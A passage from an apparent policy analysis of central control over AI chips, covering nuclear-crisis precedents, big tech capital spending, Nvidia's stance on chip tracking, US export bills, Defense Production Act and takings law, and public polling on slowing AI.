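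The nuclear record is similar. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments opened two treaties for signature on reporting nuclear accidents and helping with the response. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led to stronger inspections, though the new rules took six years to agree. Each shock led governments to accept new measures, but none revived the idea of a common owner for atomic energy, which had been offered after Hiroshima but never adopted.

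A shock can also speed up an arms race. Truman responded to the first Soviet atomic test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb about five months later. An AI disaster that seemed to be another country's fault might have the same effect, particularly if the public took it as proof of how powerful the technology was. A government frightened by an AI from one of its own companies would be more likely to want limits, but it could impose them at home without seeking global control of chips.

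The best evidence suggests that a bad accident would bring reporting rules and perhaps inspections. An accident worse than any so far might bring joint supervision by the United States and China. Governments would have less time than they had after the Cuban missile crisis, when nuclear weapons changed slowly enough for negotiators to spend years on a treaty. They would have to use whatever chip registries, inspection methods and draft agreements already existed. Those would mostly be designed for supervision, because hardly anyone has worked out the rules of a single authority in enough detail for a government to sign.

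## Whether chip owners, companies and the public would accept it

A government that joined a central authority would still have to make its companies comply. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. They bought the chips partly with borrowed money and expect to earn income from them for years. Most of these companies are American, and the US Constitution protects private property.

### What the owners have at stake

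Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

The table shows these plans alongside each company's free cash flow, the cash left after it has paid for its operations and investments. The cash figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

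| Company | Planned investment in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Three of the four are spending more than they take in, so they have to use their savings or raise money. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

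They have also promised to spend far more. Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari* puts the five companies' future commitments at $3.2 trillion, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion in purchases. Some of this is unrelated to AI. Some of the leases last 30 years, and a company that lost control of its chips would still owe rent on the buildings.

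If an authority's rules made data centres less valuable, shareholders would lose money before lenders did. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 billion, borrowing $60 billion of it. If the rules cut the data centre's value by 30 per cent, the lenders could still get their money back, but the shareholders' $40 billion would shrink to $10 billion. If the value fell by more than 40 per cent, the lenders could lose money too. The largest companies can repay their debts from their other businesses. The danger is greater for "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them.

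PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Between May and July 2026, 73 per cent expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned a cut. These customers would probably oppose any authority that could not promise to keep their existing services running.

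Investors are more divided. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase their capital spending. A company that cuts back alone may lose customers to its competitors, so some shareholders might welcome a limit on new chips that applied to everyone. They would have much less reason to welcome an authority that took over the chips their companies already owned.

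### Who might gain

Cloud companies would lose the most from allocation because their business consists largely of deciding what to do with their chips. But they might benefit from a production cap, since scarcity would make the chips they already own more valuable.

Chipmakers' support would depend largely on the design. A compute reserve that bought chips at market prices would be an enormous customer, and Nvidia might like it. Full allocation would take away Nvidia's power to choose its buyers, which it uses to reward those it favours, for example by giving its official cloud partners preferred access to scarce chips.

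AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they have fewer chips to lose. They might welcome a guaranteed supply, particularly when they rent from a competitor such as Google. CNAS reports that Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at peak hours because it was short of compute. But a fixed quota would hurt a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. If its need for compute grew at the same rate, a quota based on its use at the start of that period would have covered less than a third of what it needed by the end. A new laboratory with no record of past use might get nothing, which would benefit established laboratories and give them another reason to try to capture the authority.

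Universities could gain much more computing power. At $10,000 a chip, the $30 million for the National AI Research Resource would buy 3,000 H100-equivalents. If the governing body reserved 1 per cent of the world's stock for science, researchers would have more than 100 times as many. In return, they would have to explain their plans to officials, who could reject them.

Developers of open-weight models would have the most difficulty getting approval. An authority can stop a company's chatbot by withdrawing its chips, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from thousands of private computers, so it would have good reason to refuse compute for training one. Fist and colleagues mention a letter that Nvidia led in 2026 in support of open-weight models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in these models, because everyone who downloads a large one needs chips to run it.

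### American buyers first

In 2025 the US Senate approved a very mild form of allocation. Under the GAIN AI Act, a company that wanted a licence to export advanced chips would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* adds that foreign customers could not get better terms than American ones or use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home market. The bill's sponsors wanted to stop American start-ups from having to wait behind Chinese technology giants for chips.

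Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales* reports that Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and that its logic came from "doomer science fiction". The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported the bill. Both companies would have been among the first to receive chips under it.

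Congress dropped the provision from the final defence law, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. At a hearing a year later, Senator Jim Banks, the provision's lead sponsor, claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just told the senators that the best chips should go to American companies.

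Chipmakers will oppose even a small loss of control over their sales, and other large companies will support rules on who gets chips when they expect to benefit. Microsoft and Amazon would probably not have supported a rule that let officials give their own chips to someone else.

### Tracking the chips

In the summer of 2025, while American lawmakers were considering chip-tracking requirements, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

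Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both in August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the company's chips had hidden controls and argued that they never should, because hackers could use the controls too. His main example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still allowing officials to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it. Reber did not object to optional software that a customer installs and controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

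Nvidia's argument is a good one against secret controls and single points of failure. It applies less well to a publicly known feature that reports a chip's location but cannot switch the chip off. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make the argument, since it was trying to keep its customers in China.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee still passed the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, by 42 votes to none. Accounts differ on what that version required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, says it required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says companies could rely on their existing security practices and would not have to install location tracking or remote off-switches.

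By November the Senate had added the Act and two other bills on chip exports to its annual defence bill, and the Democratic leader in the House had promised to help keep them there, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the final text. This version would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

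An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can estimate a chip's location from network delays. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia had reportedly required it only of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

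Nvidia moved from optional software to compulsory tracking for some customers in about 16 months, though it still opposed off-switches. Officials should be somewhat sceptical when a company says a control is impossible. Nvidia was under unusual pressure, since senators were about to question Huang about smuggled chips, and it had already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Resistance to tracking suggests that companies would resist central control, which would include tracking and much more, but it is a poor guide to how hard they would resist. A company may fight a harmless first step because it fears the second, then accept the first to avoid something worse. Nvidia's change of mind is equally weak evidence that it would accept allocation. Tracking helps Nvidia keep its foreign markets open and leaves it free to choose its customers, while allocation would take that choice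 away.

A global rule might also meet less resistance than a national one in some respects. Companies often complain that export controls send customers to foreign competitors, as many did about the AI Diffusion Rule. An authority that also controlled Huawei's chips would remove that objection. It could share location data with several governments at once, which might reassure Chinese officials who suspect that American chips send information to the US government.

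### What American law allows

The US president already has some power to allocate scarce goods. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years. The Act contains two relevant powers:

- **Priorities.** The president can make a company accept an order that serves national defence and fill it before its other orders.
- **Allocation.** He can direct materials, services and facilities in whatever way he considers necessary for national defence. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can make a company set capacity aside, order it to do or stop doing something, or limit how much of a material anyone uses for a particular purpose.

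The government routinely uses priority orders for military supplies but has rarely used its allocation power since the Cold War. In April 2020 it used that power to keep scarce masks and medical gloves in the country.

The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover AI chips and data centres, although this is an inference. If so, a president could order Nvidia to supply a government laboratory before its other customers, or Microsoft to set aside a tenth of a data centre for cyber defence work.

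Controlling the whole civilian market would be harder. The president would have to find that chips were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not meet its defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The current shortage would help support the first finding, but the second looks weak because the armed forces need only a small share of the chips and could get them through priority orders.

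The Act would give even less support to a world authority. Its purpose is American national defence, so a president could not easily use it to let an international body decide which American companies get chips. That would almost certainly require a new law from Congress.

The Act also no longer allows the government to seize property, because Congress let the original seizure powers lapse in 1953. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

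### Why taking chips would cost money

Even with a new law, the US government would have to pay for any chips it took. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

The closest case is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court considered a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to a reserve to keep prices up. Growers had to give up 47 per cent one year and 30 per cent the next. They were entitled to any profit left after the programme had disposed of the raisins, but in the second year there was none. The government fined Marvin and Laura Horne about $680,000 for refusing to hand over their raisins.

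The Court ruled for the Hornes. It held that the government must pay when it takes movable goods, just as it must for land, even if the owners might receive a share of later profits. It also said that a limit on raisin production might cost farmers just as much without being a taking of this kind.

The same reasoning probably applies to chips, though the Court did not discuss them. A reserve that made companies give up chips would have to pay for them, while one that bought chips from willing sellers would not be taking them. A cap on chip production or on the size of training runs would probably need no compensation. Owners could argue that a cap was strict enough to amount to a taking, but they usually lose such cases.

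Paying owners for every AI chip in the United States would be very expensive, though not impossible. At $10,000 each, the country's 23 million H100-equivalents would cost $230 billion. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost roughly $720 billion, about what the four biggest companies are investing this year. Courts would have to decide what the chips were worth, which would be difficult in a shortage. The government would also need buildings and electricity for the chips, or would have to pay to use those of the former owners.

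Companies that rent chips might receive no compensation if the government took those chips. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, and a customer with an existing contract to buy some of that steel sued. The Supreme Court decided in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract, so it owed the customer nothing. If courts treated cloud contracts the same way, Google could receive billions of dollars for its chips, while Anthropic, which rents some of them, received nothing for losing access.

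The law therefore makes caps and licences much cheaper for the government than ownership. The cost of allocation falls somewhere in between, depending on how much control it would leave to the owners.

### Support for slowing AI down

Many people who work in AI would accept some restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to prepare to pace automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their support is worth taking seriously. But they chose to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

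Some of their employers now say similar things. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. None of these measures would require either company to hand over control of its compute. A slowdown could also suit companies that are already in the lead.

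The American public is also worried. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. In a similar Pew Research Center survey in February, which let adults answer "not sure", 63 per cent said AI was advancing "too quickly" and 16 per cent were not sure, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

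About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many wanted the government to protect workers, though a body set up to prevent catastrophe might do little for them. Slightly less than half thought competing with China was as important.

In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful AI development and 2 in 10 preferred moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The voters showed little agreement about who should regulate AI, and about 4 in 10 trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on the issue.

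None of these questions was about a world authority over compute, and people who want slower AI do not necessarily support one. They might instead want a new safety law, fewer data centres or a ban on superintelligence.

An older poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, came somewhat closer. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans how the United States should use its lead. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50 per cent wanted the United States to enforce strict safety rules and testing so that no country could build a powerful AI system. Only 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. But the voters who chose enforcement were endorsing American power over other countries, and they might answer quite differently if asked whether a body that included China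 should decide how many chips American companies could use.
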